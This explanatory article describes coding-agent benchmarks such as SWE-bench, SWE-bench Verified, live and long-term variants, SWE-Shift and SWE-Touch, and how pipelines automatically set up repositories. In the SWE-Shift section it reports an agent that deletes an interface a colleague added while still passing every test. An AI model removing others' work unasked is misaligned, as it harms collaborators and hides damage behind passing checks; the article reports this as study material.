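# Benchmarks for AI software maintenance on evolving repositories, compared with fixed coding benchmarks

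## How coding agents are tested on real repositories

A software maintenance benchmark is a collection of repair jobs taken from the history of real programs, with automatic checks of whether each repair works. Researchers and AI companies use these benchmarks to measure coding agents, which are language models set up to read a program's files, edit them and run commands with little human help. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, dates from 2023. It is fixed, meaning that its builders collected the tasks once and have since only corrected them. The programs have kept changing, however, and newer models may have been trained on the solutions. Other researchers have therefore built live benchmarks, which regularly add new tasks, and benchmarks that change the software a program depends on or require an agent to build on its own earlier edits. Nearly all of these benchmarks reuse part of SWE-bench's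 method.

### Repositories, issues and tests

Programmers keep a program's files in a repository, a folder that also stores its own history. Each saved change is a commit, and anyone with a copy of the repository can restore the code as it was at any commit. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, mostly keep their repositories on public websites such as GitHub. Users report bugs or request features there by filing issues, which are written in ordinary language. A developer who has written a fix or a new feature submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the code. If the people in charge of the project accept the change, they merge it into the main version.

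Most well-kept projects also have a test suite, a set of small programs that run the project's code on chosen inputs and check the results. A test for a calendar program might compute the day after 28 February 2023 and fail unless the result is 1 March. Developers run the suite after a change to see whether they have broken anything. When careful developers fix a bug, they also add a test that would have caught it, a practice the benchmarks depend on.

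Software maintenance is the work done on a program after it is built, such as fixing faults, adding features, speeding up slow parts and keeping pace with other software. It often accounts for about two-thirds of software's lifetime cost, according to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025). Little of this work resembles the tests that first made code-writing models well known. The standard test was HumanEval, which Mark Chen and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It has 164 Python tasks, each with a written description and some test cases, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024). Each task ends once the model has written a short piece of code from the description.

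A maintainer starts with hundreds of thousands of lines of other people's code and a bug report that may not identify where the fault is. Finding the right line can take longer than changing it, and the change must not break anything else. A model could score perfectly on HumanEval without opening an existing file, which is why Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*.

### From a merged fix to a task

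When a developer fixes a reported bug and adds a test for it, the project's history records a problem (the issue), a solution (the fix) and a way to check other solutions (the test). To collect many such cases, Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They linked each pull request to its issue by searching its text for phrases such as "fixes #24". About 11,400 candidates remained.

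A script then split each pull request into two patches, which are text files that list lines to remove and lines to add. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path went into the test patch. All other changes went into the reference patch, which is the developers' own solution. Many papers call it the gold patch.

To check that each task worked, the team next restored the project to the commit just before the fix and installed it. They applied the test patch alone and ran the tests in the files it touched, then added the reference patch and ran the same tests again. A fail-to-pass test fails in the first run and passes in the second, so it detects the problem in the issue. A pass-to-pass test passes in both, so it can show whether a new patch breaks something that used to work. The team threw out any candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or that would not install and run. They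 also removed tasks whose tests called a function introduced by the fix, since nobody can be expected to guess its name.

That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests at the start. Much of the work went into installation, because old code needs old versions of Python and third-party libraries. The team worked out a setup by hand for each release of each project and wrote a separate parser for each project's test output. The install steps, test command and parser together make up a project's adapter, which lets one evaluation program run many different projects.

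SWE-bench tasks come from large codebases but mostly require small changes. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, excluding tests, while the median reference patch changes about 15 lines in a single function. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks, while Flask, another web framework, supplies 11, so overall scores depend heavily on performance on the Django tasks.

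### The scoring rule

An agent receives the issue text and the old code, but not the tests. Jimenez and colleagues also left out any comment written after work on the fix had begun, because later comments might reveal the solution. When the agent finishes, the evaluation program takes a clean copy of the old code, installs it, applies the test patch and the agent's patch, and runs the tests.

The task counts as resolved only if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and a patch that will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to fix its format, scores zero. The resolved rate is the share of tasks the agent resolves. Jiang and colleagues found this metric in 76.4% of the 242 papers they surveyed.

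HumanEval came with a different measure, pass@k, which still appears in reports on coding agents. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task passes all the tests. To estimate it, an evaluator generates n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the number c that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n without putting any back, are all failures. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts pass, so pass@1 is 0.25, and the formula gives 0.948 for pass@10. Treating 0.25 as the true success rate and computing 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10 gives 0.944 instead. The gap is small here, but Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut gives too low an answer on average, and it would make results hard to compare between evaluators who drew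 different numbers of samples.

A resolved rate from one attempt per task is pass@1 averaged over the tasks. Pass@k with a larger k is less informative about maintenance, because a project's owner has no hidden tests to pick out the one good patch among ten.

A fix that passes the tests is also not necessarily a good one. Tests detect only the faults they exercise, and Jimenez and colleagues warned at the outset that code from language models was often less thorough, efficient or readable than the human version, even when it ran correctly. The resolved rate does not measure these shortcomings.

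### One task: django-11099

Websites built with Django can check a new username against a regular expression, a pattern that describes which text to accept. The pattern used to be `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `^` marks the start of the text and the `$` marks the end. The square brackets list the permitted characters, which are letters, digits and the underscore (all covered by `\w`) and the punctuation marks `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. The plus sign after the brackets allows one or more of these characters.

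In Python, `$` matches at the end of the text but also just before a final newline, so the validator accepted usernames ending in a newline. Robert Grosse reported this to the project in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* and proposed `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, since `\Z` matches only at the very end. The developer who made the fix found that `^` already behaved exactly like `\A` in this setting, so they kept it and only changed `$` to `\Z`.

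The reference patch, printed in full in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines of one file. One line is in the check for ASCII usernames, and the other is in the check that also allows letters from other alphabets. The test patch adds a name with a trailing newline to the names that the checks must reject.

Suppose an agent gets Grosse's report and the Django code of March 2019. If it corrects only the ASCII check, the test for the other check still fails and the task is unresolved. If it writes a pattern so strict that it rejects every username, it also fails, because Django's tests require it to accept names such as "joe", "René" and "jean-marc". If it follows Grosse's suggestion exactly, its patch differs from the developers' patch but behaves identically, and both username tests pass.

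The task has two flaws. First, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists three fail-to-pass tests, but only two concern usernames. The third checks a sentence of advice about choosing a password, which the fix does not touch. It probably went from fail to pass because of how the tests ran or how the parser read their log, but an agent still has to pass it. Second, the issue gives away nearly the whole answer, including which part of Django to edit. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Aleithan and colleagues that found the solution spelled out in the issue for 32.67% of SWE-bench tasks. Success on such tasks shows that an agent can navigate a large program and follow an instruction, but it is little evidence that the agent can diagnose a fault.

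### The harness around the model

A language model by itself only produces text. The agent harness, or scaffold, is the program around it that supplies the instructions, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and determines when to stop. A resolved rate therefore measures the combined performance of the model and its harness.

The first SWE-bench results came from models with almost no harness. A keyword search selected files that seemed relevant to the issue, and the model had to write a patch in one attempt, without looking at other files or running anything. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Giving it the files that the developers had edited raised this only to 4.8%, so poor search was not the only problem. Better harnesses raised scores substantially. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based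 harness and 28.3% with one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

One way to compare models fairly is to hold the harness constant. The SWE-bench website has a "Bash Only" ranking that uses the same simple agent program and instructions for every model. But such a ranking leaves out whatever a company has gained by building a better harness for its own model, as Willison (2026) noted in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

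### SWE-bench Verified

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue is that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the agent never sees. OpenAI, which wanted to use SWE-bench to track how much software work its models could do on their own, concluded that such tasks made the models look weaker than they were.

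In 2024, OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 (worst) on whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 from any of them on either question removed the task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Together with other defects, these problems eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that this strict rule would also remove some sound tasks. To build the 500-task SWE-bench Verified from the remainder, it included as many of the more time-consuming tasks as it could and chose the rest at random.

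GPT-4o's score with the best open harness rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on the new 500-task one. A larger share of easier tasks explains part of the rise, since reviewers estimated that fewer than a tenth of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as you would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks at every level. The share of Django tasks also grew, from 37% in the original to 46%, or 231 of the 500 by Willison's count.

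The two teams also released a new evaluation program that runs each task in a container, a sealed environment with the project and its dependencies already in place. A stored copy of such a container, called an environment image, is meant to make the tests run the same way each time. Some differences between laboratories remain. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results use only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own machines.

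SWE-bench Verified became the benchmark that companies cited when they released a model. Claude 4.5 Opus led the February 2026 "Bash Only" ranking, resolving 76.8% of the tasks. That month, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, citing faulty tests and models that could reproduce memorized fixes.

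## Four ways a benchmark can follow changing software

SWE-bench turned Django's username fix into a task by giving every agent the same issue, code and library versions. Its evaluation program discards each agent's patch after scoring it. Other benchmarks add new tasks, update the software that old code depends on, keep the agent's edits in place for the next task, or change something while the agent is still working. A benchmark can do any one of these without the others, and each exposes failures that a fixed task doesn't reveal.

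### What can change, and what it exposes

Adding new tasks guards against memorization. An agent that resolves the username task today may have worked out that the pattern needs `\Z`, or its model may have seen Django's fix during training, and the score is the same either way. A model trained before last month cannot have seen a fix that developers wrote last week. New tasks also expose harnesses that their makers have tuned to a familiar test set. A benchmark is live only if the additions continue. A single cutoff rules out memorization only for models trained before it. Many builders choose recent material only at launch, so *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*, a 2025 survey of coding benchmarks, lists "time-cutoff" and "updates" as separate defenses.

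Dependency drift breaks code that nobody has changed. Most Python projects call functions from libraries that other people maintain, and when a new version of a library drops a function, the old calls fail. A benchmark can test whether agents can repair this by keeping a project's code as it was and installing newer libraries, as *TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) does. The agent gets no bug report and has to work out from the error messages what the new library requires. SWE-bench's environment images exclude this work because they are designed to keep old code running.

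If the agent's own edits stay in place, its earlier design choices also affect its later work. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from its set of 21 C++ tasks, in which three successive requests require the agent to make an addition function work for more types of number. Of the 23 combinations of model and setup tested, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. The copies pass every test, but each further type will need another copy, a problem that a test after one request cannot reveal. A single generic definition would have covered all the types.

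A long task does not necessarily require an agent to extend its own finished code. The agent may work for hours on one request and receive one grade at the end. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) therefore divides each of its 69 tasks into 5 to 15 dependent steps. The code accumulates across these steps, whether or not the agent remembers writing it. As *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a repository can evolve while the agent working on it stays the same.

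The last kind of change comes from outside while the agent is working on a request. A colleague edits the same file, a login session expires, or the person who made the request revises it. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analyzed a collection of real coding sessions and found that the user changed the repository in 59.0% of them. An agent that read a file twenty steps ago may be working from an outdated version. In a frozen task, only the agent's own actions can make what it has read outdated.

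### LiveCodeBench and other hard cases

A benchmark can be live, meaning that it keeps adding new problems, without testing software maintenance. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem is a self-contained puzzle with no repository, and the model's main task is to write a short program that solves it. The contests supply new problems every week, and each problem carries its contest date, so an evaluator can limit a test to problems released after a model's training cutoff. AtCoder provides its full tests, but LeetCode does not, so the team had GPT-4 Turbo write small programs that generate valid test inputs.

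A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the DeepSeek model's drop. On AtCoder problems, however, scores stayed fairly level for all models. The DeepSeek model had probably seen many of the LeetCode solutions, but a problem older than a model's cutoff is not necessarily in its training data.

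LiveCodeBench has also, in practice, stopped adding new problems. Its sixth release has 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025, and no later release had appeared by July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*. It has no unseen problems left for a model with a training cutoff after April 2025. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived its ranking, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), and no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have bunched near the top, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.52%.

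SWE-bench is the reverse case, with real repositories but no new tasks. SWE-bench-Live and *SWE-rebench* (2025) keep its format and add new tasks. Zhang, He and colleagues planned monthly updates for SWE-bench-Live in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025). But a task from last month can still be an isolated snapshot, in which the agent starts from the developers' code, submits one patch and never has to build on that patch. Zhang and colleagues also keep dependencies from changing by restricting the package installer to versions that existed at the time of the task's starting commit. Fujii and colleagues use the same method with a later date to produce dependency drift.

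*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify because it tests long-term work but is itself a fixed benchmark. It gives an agent the code from the start of a stretch of real project history, 233 days long on average, and the agent works toward the end point over many rounds, keeping its own code throughout. The 100 stretches are always the same, and the team chose periods in which the dependencies did not change.

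"Live" and "long-term" are therefore independent properties. A benchmark is live if its builders keep adding new tasks, and long-term if the effects of an agent's edits carry over into later work. SWE-bench is neither, SWE-bench-Live is only live, and SWE-CI is only long-term. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents another benchmark that is only long-term, built from sequences of dependent development goals. No benchmark in the table below is both. One could exist, but its builders would have to wait 233 days for a new 233-day stretch of history, and by then newer models may have trained on the beginning of it.

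In the table, "yes" under a kind of change means that the benchmark makes it part of the test.

| Benchmark | New tasks | Newer dependencies | Agent's edits carry over | Change during a task | Tasks public | Who wrote the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | No | No | No | No | Yes | Project developers |
| LiveCodeBench | Until April 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | Contest sites; generators written by GPT-4 Turbo |
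| SWE-bench-Live | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Project developers |
| TimeMachine-bench | Possible for the full set; the hand-checked subset is fixed | Yes | No | No | Yes | Project developers |
| SWE-CI | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Project developers |
| SWE-Milestone | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Project developers |
| Needle in the Repo | No | No | In 11 of 21 tasks | No | Yes | Benchmark builders |
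| SWE-Touch | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Project developers |
| SWE-Shift | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Project developers and benchmark builders |

All nine benchmarks publish their tasks, so even the newest tasks can end up in training data. The last column partly follows from the others. When a benchmark replays a real change from a project, the developers' tests usually cover it. Benchmark builders who invent a change often have to write the checks too, so the score depends on what they consider a good response.

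### Changing a task midway: SWE-Shift

An agent that fails after a mid-task change might have failed anyway. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares matched runs with and without the change. The agent begins an ordinary repair task, taken from SWE-bench Verified in half the scenarios. After a set number of actions, the evaluation program saves the files, the agent's message history and the state of its tools, then restores this saved state twice. The agent carries on undisturbed in the Clean continuation and faces a change in the Shifted one. Because both continuations share the same start, a lucky or unlucky start cannot explain a difference between them, although random variation afterwards still could.

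The benchmark has 120 such changes, built on 23 snapshots from 17 repositories. They fall into 12 types, including edits by users and colleagues, changes to tools or login sessions, revised goals, and test results that describe an earlier state of the code. For each change, the builders checked that an agent ignoring it would fail and that the task could still be completed correctly. They introduced each change at nine points, which gives 1,080 pairs of continuations for each of the 17 systems tested.

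For each pair, let C be 1 if the Clean continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let S be the same for the Shifted one. Leaving out the weights that make the 12 types count equally, the conditional retention rate is

$$\text{CRR} = \frac{\sum C S}{\sum C}$$

This is the share of Clean successes that are also successes after the change. The main score, the paired success rate, is the share of all pairs in which both continuations succeed, with added credit for tasks the agent finished before the change.

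All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, succeeded in 67.35% of Clean continuations and 24.79% of Shifted ones, with a retention rate of 30.20%. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest retention rate, 34.63%, but succeeded in only 20.50% of Clean continuations, so success in Clean continuations is evidently a poor guide to retention.

Results varied greatly by type of change. Kimi-K3 reached a paired success rate of 63.50% when a user added code in the area the agent was editing, but every system scored zero when tools or sessions changed or when evidence went stale.

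When every score is zero, the checks deserve a close look. Depending on the scenario, a Shifted continuation has requirements that a Clean one does not, such as that the agent inspect the current state after the change and before its next edit. In one scikit-learn scenario, the agent's code passed the original task checks but the continuation failed, partly because the agent had not consulted the current evidence again before editing. Some maintainers would accept that if the code was correct. The fall from 67% to 25% therefore reflects both incorrect code and missed procedural steps. The benchmark's construction is also somewhat circular, because Huang and colleagues built and audited the first 24 scenarios with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the systems they tested. That system shows no obvious advantage, as its score fell from 46.22% to 12.56%.

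In a Django scenario, while the agent works, a colleague adds an interface that controls when Django may combine migrations, the steps that update a database's structure. The agent uses the interface at first, then deletes it while fixing the original issue. All 39 original tests pass, so SWE-bench's scoring rule would count the task as resolved despite the deletion.

In SWE-Touch, Tan and colleagues test the opposite situation. Their program inserts a small edit that conflicts with the task and a message that attributes the edit to the user. The agent has to override the edit to succeed. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, this lowered the resolved rates of nine models by an average of 7.7 percentage points (range 1.3 to 16.5). The conflicting code remained at the end of 63.3% of the failed runs. An agent that always kept other people's edits would do badly on these tasks, while one that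 always removed them would fail the Django scenario. The losses are much smaller than in SWE-Shift, but the two benchmarks tested mostly different models. SWE-Touch also makes only one type of change and scores the final code with the ordinary tests.

Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of their systems by announcing the change, supplying an up-to-date view of the workspace and deleting the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the paired success rate by 6 to 9 points, but no system got above 17.54%. For four of the five, deleting the old conversation added the most, which suggests that outdated messages were misleading the agents. Raising the budget from 4 million to 16 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) added under 0.3 points.

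### What a fixed set offers in return

These experiments rely on fixed tasks. Huang and colleagues can compare Clean and Shifted runs because both require the same underlying repair, and Tan and colleagues can rank nine models because all nine attempted the same 200 tasks. Fixed tasks also allow comparisons across years. A laboratory can run a new model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and compare it with one from 2024, or rerun the old model to check its published score.

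On a live benchmark, a model's score can change because the problems change. Codestral, a code-writing model, scored 36.5% on LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. It may have seen some of the earlier problems in training, or the later ones may be harder. On a fixed benchmark the tasks stay the same, so an eight-point change in the same model's score would have to come from something else, such as the harness, the test machines or random variation.

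A fixed set also gives people time to examine it. OpenAI's screening came the year after SWE-bench's release and produced an estimate of how long a person would need to fix each task in SWE-bench Verified. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) uses those estimates to sort tasks into easy, medium and hard. Fujii and colleagues can generate new tasks automatically, but even they keep a fixed subset so that people can examine it. One of them checked 196 repositories by hand to find 100 that an agent could certainly repair without reverting to older libraries. When a benchmark is updated monthly, people have only a few weeks for such checks before the next tasks arrive.

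## Making a repository runnable automatically

Before anyone can check a new task, someone has to get the old code running. Zhang and colleagues call this the most labor-intensive step in building such a benchmark. They report that setting up the 2,438 Python tasks in SWE-Gym took more than 200 hours, and that 68 annotators took about a year to create the 1,632 tasks in Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages. At that pace, a live benchmark's tasks would be old before anyone could use them, so the builders of live benchmarks use language models for the setup.

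Automating repository setup is hard because projects differ so much. Installation instructions are often incomplete, and two commits from the same project may need different libraries, so a setup that works for one task can fail for the next. SWE-bench used a handwritten setup for each release of 12 projects, which would be impractical for thousands of projects.

GitTaskBench leaves the agent to set up the repository itself. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agents failed to get the code running in 65% of cases, before they had started on the task. A low score on such a benchmark could mean that an agent is bad at fixing bugs or only that it is bad at installing software. Most benchmarks therefore give the agent a project that already runs.

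### The four parts of an adapter

An adapter starts with a base image, a stored container with an operating system and one version of a programming language, such as Linux with Python 3.11. The install steps add third-party libraries and the project. The test command runs the project's tests, and the log parser turns the printed results into a list of tests marked as passed, failed or skipped.

*SWE-rebench* gives an example of setup instructions that a language model wrote for a plugin to flake8, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. The project's files listed Python 3.6 to 3.10 as supported, and the model chose 3.9. It copied the install command, `pip install -e .[dev]`, from the developers' notes. The test command in those notes also measured how much of the code the tests exercise. The model replaced it with `pytest tests/test_bugbear.py`, which uses the test program pytest,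 and added pytest to the dependencies because the project did not list it. A wrong guess at any of these points could have left the tests unable to run.

The `-e` in the install command makes Python use the project's source files where they are, so an agent's edits take effect at once. Code in languages such as C++ and Rust must first be compiled into a separate program file. If nobody recompiles after a patch, the tests run the old program and the patch appears to do nothing. Adapters for these languages therefore need a rebuild command.

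The parser has to recover the name and result of every test, because the scoring rule counts a missing test as a failure. This is easy for Go projects, where the standard test program prints lines such as `--- PASS: TestParse (0.02s)` that a single regular expression can read. In Scala, the order and even the names of the tests can vary between runs, so *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) reads the results from a structured report file instead. C and C++ projects use several test programs with different output formats.

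Many benchmarks store their tasks in a format that started with SWE-bench. Each record holds the starting commit, the issue text, the reference and test patches, and the lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. For SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues added the name of the environment image, the test commands and the type of log parser. Existing agents can attempt the new tasks because they still receive an issue and a codebase, but some harnesses may still need adapting. Zhang and colleagues ran the Agentless harness without its final step, which uses a project's tests to choose among several patches, because adapting that step would have taken too much effort.

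### A shell or a recipe

RepoLaunch, the tool used to set up repositories for SWE-bench-Live, works much as a new developer would. In the original version, which Zhang and colleagues describe, a language model picks out files likely to explain the setup from a list of the project's files, such as the README, the installation guide and the configuration for the project's automatic tests. It reads them and chooses a base image. A program then starts a container from that image and opens a shell, where an agent can type commands and see their output.

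A setup agent then installs the project by trial and error. If a command fails, the agent reads the error message, searches the web or the project's issue tracker if necessary, and tries something else. When it judges the setup complete or runs out of steps, a second agent verifies the result. This agent has to find a test command that prints a result for every test. It is instructed not to repair anything, so it reports problems to the setup agent. It is allowed to accept a few failing tests, since old projects often have some. Once it approves the setup, the program saves the container as the task's environment image.

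SWE-rebench, from researchers at the cloud company Nebius, originally set up repositories without giving its language model a shell. It grouped tasks by project version, so that tasks from versions 1.2.3 and 1.2.7 shared one setup, and used the latest commit in each group. The researchers reasoned that developers usually keep dependencies compatible within such a group and that later commits often include fixes to the setup. The model chose up to ten relevant files, read them and wrote an install recipe in a fixed format, which a script then carried out. If an error occurred, the model received the recipe and the end of the error log and wrote a corrected version. It produced up to three candidate recipes this way.

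The Nebius team compared recipes with an agent that had a shell on 18 SWE-bench tasks. One recipe per task gave a working setup for 6 tasks, three recipes for 8 and ten recipes for 9. A single attempt by the agent also succeeded on 8, but it used far more computing power, so the team chose recipes. The comparison was small, and the team had used the same tasks to choose its prompts.

Badertdinov and colleagues changed their minds after a larger comparison for SWE-rebench V2, which covers 20 programming languages. They used 103 repositories for which people had already written working setups, and counted an attempt as a success only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the human setup. The recipe method succeeded in 12.1% of single attempts, and allowing ten attempts raised this to only 15.7%. An agent using the same language model in a shell succeeded in up to 27.1% of single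 attempts, and at least one of its ten attempts worked in 62.7% of cases. Even an agent with a much smaller model beat the recipe method, succeeding in 17.4% of single attempts.

Extra attempts probably help the recipe method little, because the model starts from the same files each time and may overlook the same missing system library. An agent can run shell commands to find out what is missing. Badertdinov and colleagues switched to agents for the new version, though they made only one attempt per repository to save computing time.

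### Library versions from the right date

Many Python projects list the libraries they need without specifying versions, so the installer, pip, fetches the newest ones. Suppose a task starts from a March 2024 commit of a project that lists NumPy, a library for numerical work, without a version. Today pip would install NumPy 2, which came out in June 2024 and removed some names that older code relied on. Tests could then fail for reasons unrelated to the issue.

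RepoLaunch avoids this with a proxy program between pip and the public package index. When pip requests the list of NumPy versions, the proxy returns only those released by the date of the task's starting commit. The newest of these is 1.26.4, from February 2024, so pip installs the version a developer would have received at the time. Zhang and colleagues say this significantly raised the success rate of their setups.

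*SWE-rebench* installs whatever library versions the recipe and the package index provide. If the tests run, it records the exact version of every library so that newer releases don't break later rebuilds. But if a newer library has already broken the old code, the task is lost unless the recipe happens to name an older version.

Stored environment images preserve the installed libraries in either case, but a test may download a file from a website that later closes. Rebuilding an image also depends on system packages that may have disappeared. Badertdinov and colleagues plan to rebuild their images periodically for this reason.

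### Checking that each task works

Once a project runs, the pipelines repeat SWE-bench's check for fail-to-pass tests, but they differ in how many tests they run.

The original SWE-rebench ran only the test files that the pull request changed. Tests that failed before the fix had to pass after it, and tests that already passed had to keep passing (pass-to-pass tests). SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench V2 run the project's whole test suite. The median SWE-bench-Live task has 1,865 pass-to-pass tests, compared with 51 in SWE-bench, so it is much more likely to detect a change that breaks a distant part of the program, but a test is also more likely to fail by chance.

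Programmers call a test flaky, or unstable, if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. It may depend on how fast the machine is, for example, or on a network connection. To find such tests, builders run the same code several times and discard tasks whose results change. If a test fails at random with probability *p* in each run, the probability that *k* runs all give the same result is

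$$(1-p)^k + p^k$$

With three runs, a test that fails half the time goes undetected in 25% of cases, one that fails 10% of the time in 73%, and one that fails 1% of the time in 97%. Repetition therefore removes most of the very unstable tests but leaves most of the mildly unstable ones. If a task had ten tests that each failed 1% of the time, a correct patch would be marked wrong in nearly 10% of evaluations.

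Badertdinov and colleagues ran each candidate three times and dropped 970 of 33,049 tasks, or about 3%, at this step. The formula suggests that some unstable tests remain among the rest, so a single failure on one of them is weak evidence that the patch was bad.

The Nebius team also corrected a weakness in how SWE-bench extracts patches. SWE-bench compares the code before a developer started work with the code after the change was merged. If other developers merged changes in the meantime, the patch can include their work, along with tests for features not mentioned in the issue. SWE-rebench compares the starting code with the last commit in the developer's own branch, if that commit is still available.

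### SWE-Bench++ and features that do not exist yet

*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) handles 11 programming languages by leaving less of the setup to the language model. For each language, people write a template that fixes the overall structure, and the model fills in blanks such as the Java version, the build command and the test command. If the build fails, the model is given the error and tries again, up to five times.

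In one example, the test command for a Java project named a module called "project-aggregator". The build tool reported that no such module existed and listed the ones that did, and the model replaced the wrong name with two from the list. Once the build works, the pipeline runs the tests, and a model judges whether any failures come from the environment. A failure caused by a bug in the project is acceptable, but one caused by a missing system library sends the setup back for repair. On the same 2,377 Python pull requests, this approach produced 2.37 times as many working environments as SetUpAgent, an earlier tool that takes its commands from the project's documentation.

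The pipeline first tries to read test results with fixed parsers for common test programs. If none of them can read the output, a language model writes a new parser, a method that Wang and colleagues call adaptive parsing. A parser that wrongly marks every test as passed would appear correct on a project whose tests all pass. To catch this, a model changes a test so that it must fail, and the pipeline checks that the parser reports the failure. Without the model-written parsers, the final dataset would have been about 16% smaller.

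The other main addition concerns new features. Suppose a pull request adds a function, `export_csv`, to a Java program, along with a test that calls it. With only the test patch applied, that function does not exist, so the tests cannot compile and none produces a result. A pipeline that needs results from both runs must discard the task.

SWE-Bench++ instead compares three versions of the code: the original, one with only the new tests, and one with the whole pull request. Wang and colleagues call this the State-Differential Oracle, where "oracle" is the programmers' term for whatever decides whether a program's result is correct. If the second version fails to build but the other two build, the tests probably need a feature that the pull request adds. The pipeline then counts the new tests that pass in the complete version as fail-to-pass tests. In a sample of 488 tasks, 38.5% of the issues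 were requests for new features, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench.

But an agent cannot guess that the function should be called `export_csv`, so the SWE-bench team removed such tasks. Wang and colleagues keep many of them and add the required function names from the reference patch to the issue as hints. The agent may therefore know something that the person who filed the issue did not. The rule also gives weaker evidence about each test. If nothing compiled without the feature, a new test of old behavior also counts as a fail-to-pass test, even though it would have passed if it could have run.

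### How many candidates survive

The original SWE-rebench pipeline started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 repositories written mainly in Python. Simple filters reduced these to about 153,400 candidates. The issue had to be resolved, and the pull request had to be merged, linked to no other issue, and limited to 15 changed files, including both tests and other code. Automatic setup and validation then left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, which is 14% of the candidates and 4.7% of the original pull requests.

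The pipeline found a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. A smaller share of candidates became tasks because, even in those repositories, the recipes for other versions may fail or a pull request may have no test that goes from fail to pass.

The first SWE-rebench benchmark scored models on 294 of the dataset's 21,336 tasks, drawn from 169 repositories. The team chose issues from 2025 whose reference patches changed at most three files and contained no more than 500 words, and left out tasks that a language model had rated as very difficult. Most of the dataset is training data for agents.

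Badertdinov and colleagues started version 2 from a much larger pool of 29.5 million pull requests. Of these, 8.6 million changed tests, and only about 806,000 of those were linked to an issue. After choosing repositories, the team had 583,809 candidates, which yielded 32,079 tasks. Because so many pull requests had no linked issue, the team also released more than 120,000 tasks whose descriptions a language model wrote from the pull request and its patch. Of the 509 such descriptions they checked, 23% revealed at least some detail of the solution, so they recommend these tasks for training with some caution.

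RepoLaunch's newer version loses candidates at different points. The table sums the figures Li and colleagues reported for six groups of non-Python languages when they extended SWE-bench-Live.

| Requirement | Candidates left | Share kept at this step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull request with a linked issue | 8,100 | |
| A model judges the issue and tests suitable | 3,320 | 41% |
| The project builds and its tests run | 2,698 | 81% |
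| The rebuild command and log parser work | 2,418 | 90% |
| At least one fail-to-pass test | 1,077 | 45% |

Setup eliminates far fewer candidates here than unsuitable issues or missing tests do. The last step could hide more setup errors, since a badly built project or a faulty parser can also make a fail-to-pass test disappear. Li and colleagues checked this on tasks from older benchmarks, where people had already confirmed that such tests existed. RepoLaunch recovered the tests in 98 of the 107 cases that reached this step. Most of the candidates lost at the end of the table therefore probably never had a suitable test.

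### Success rates and costs in 2026

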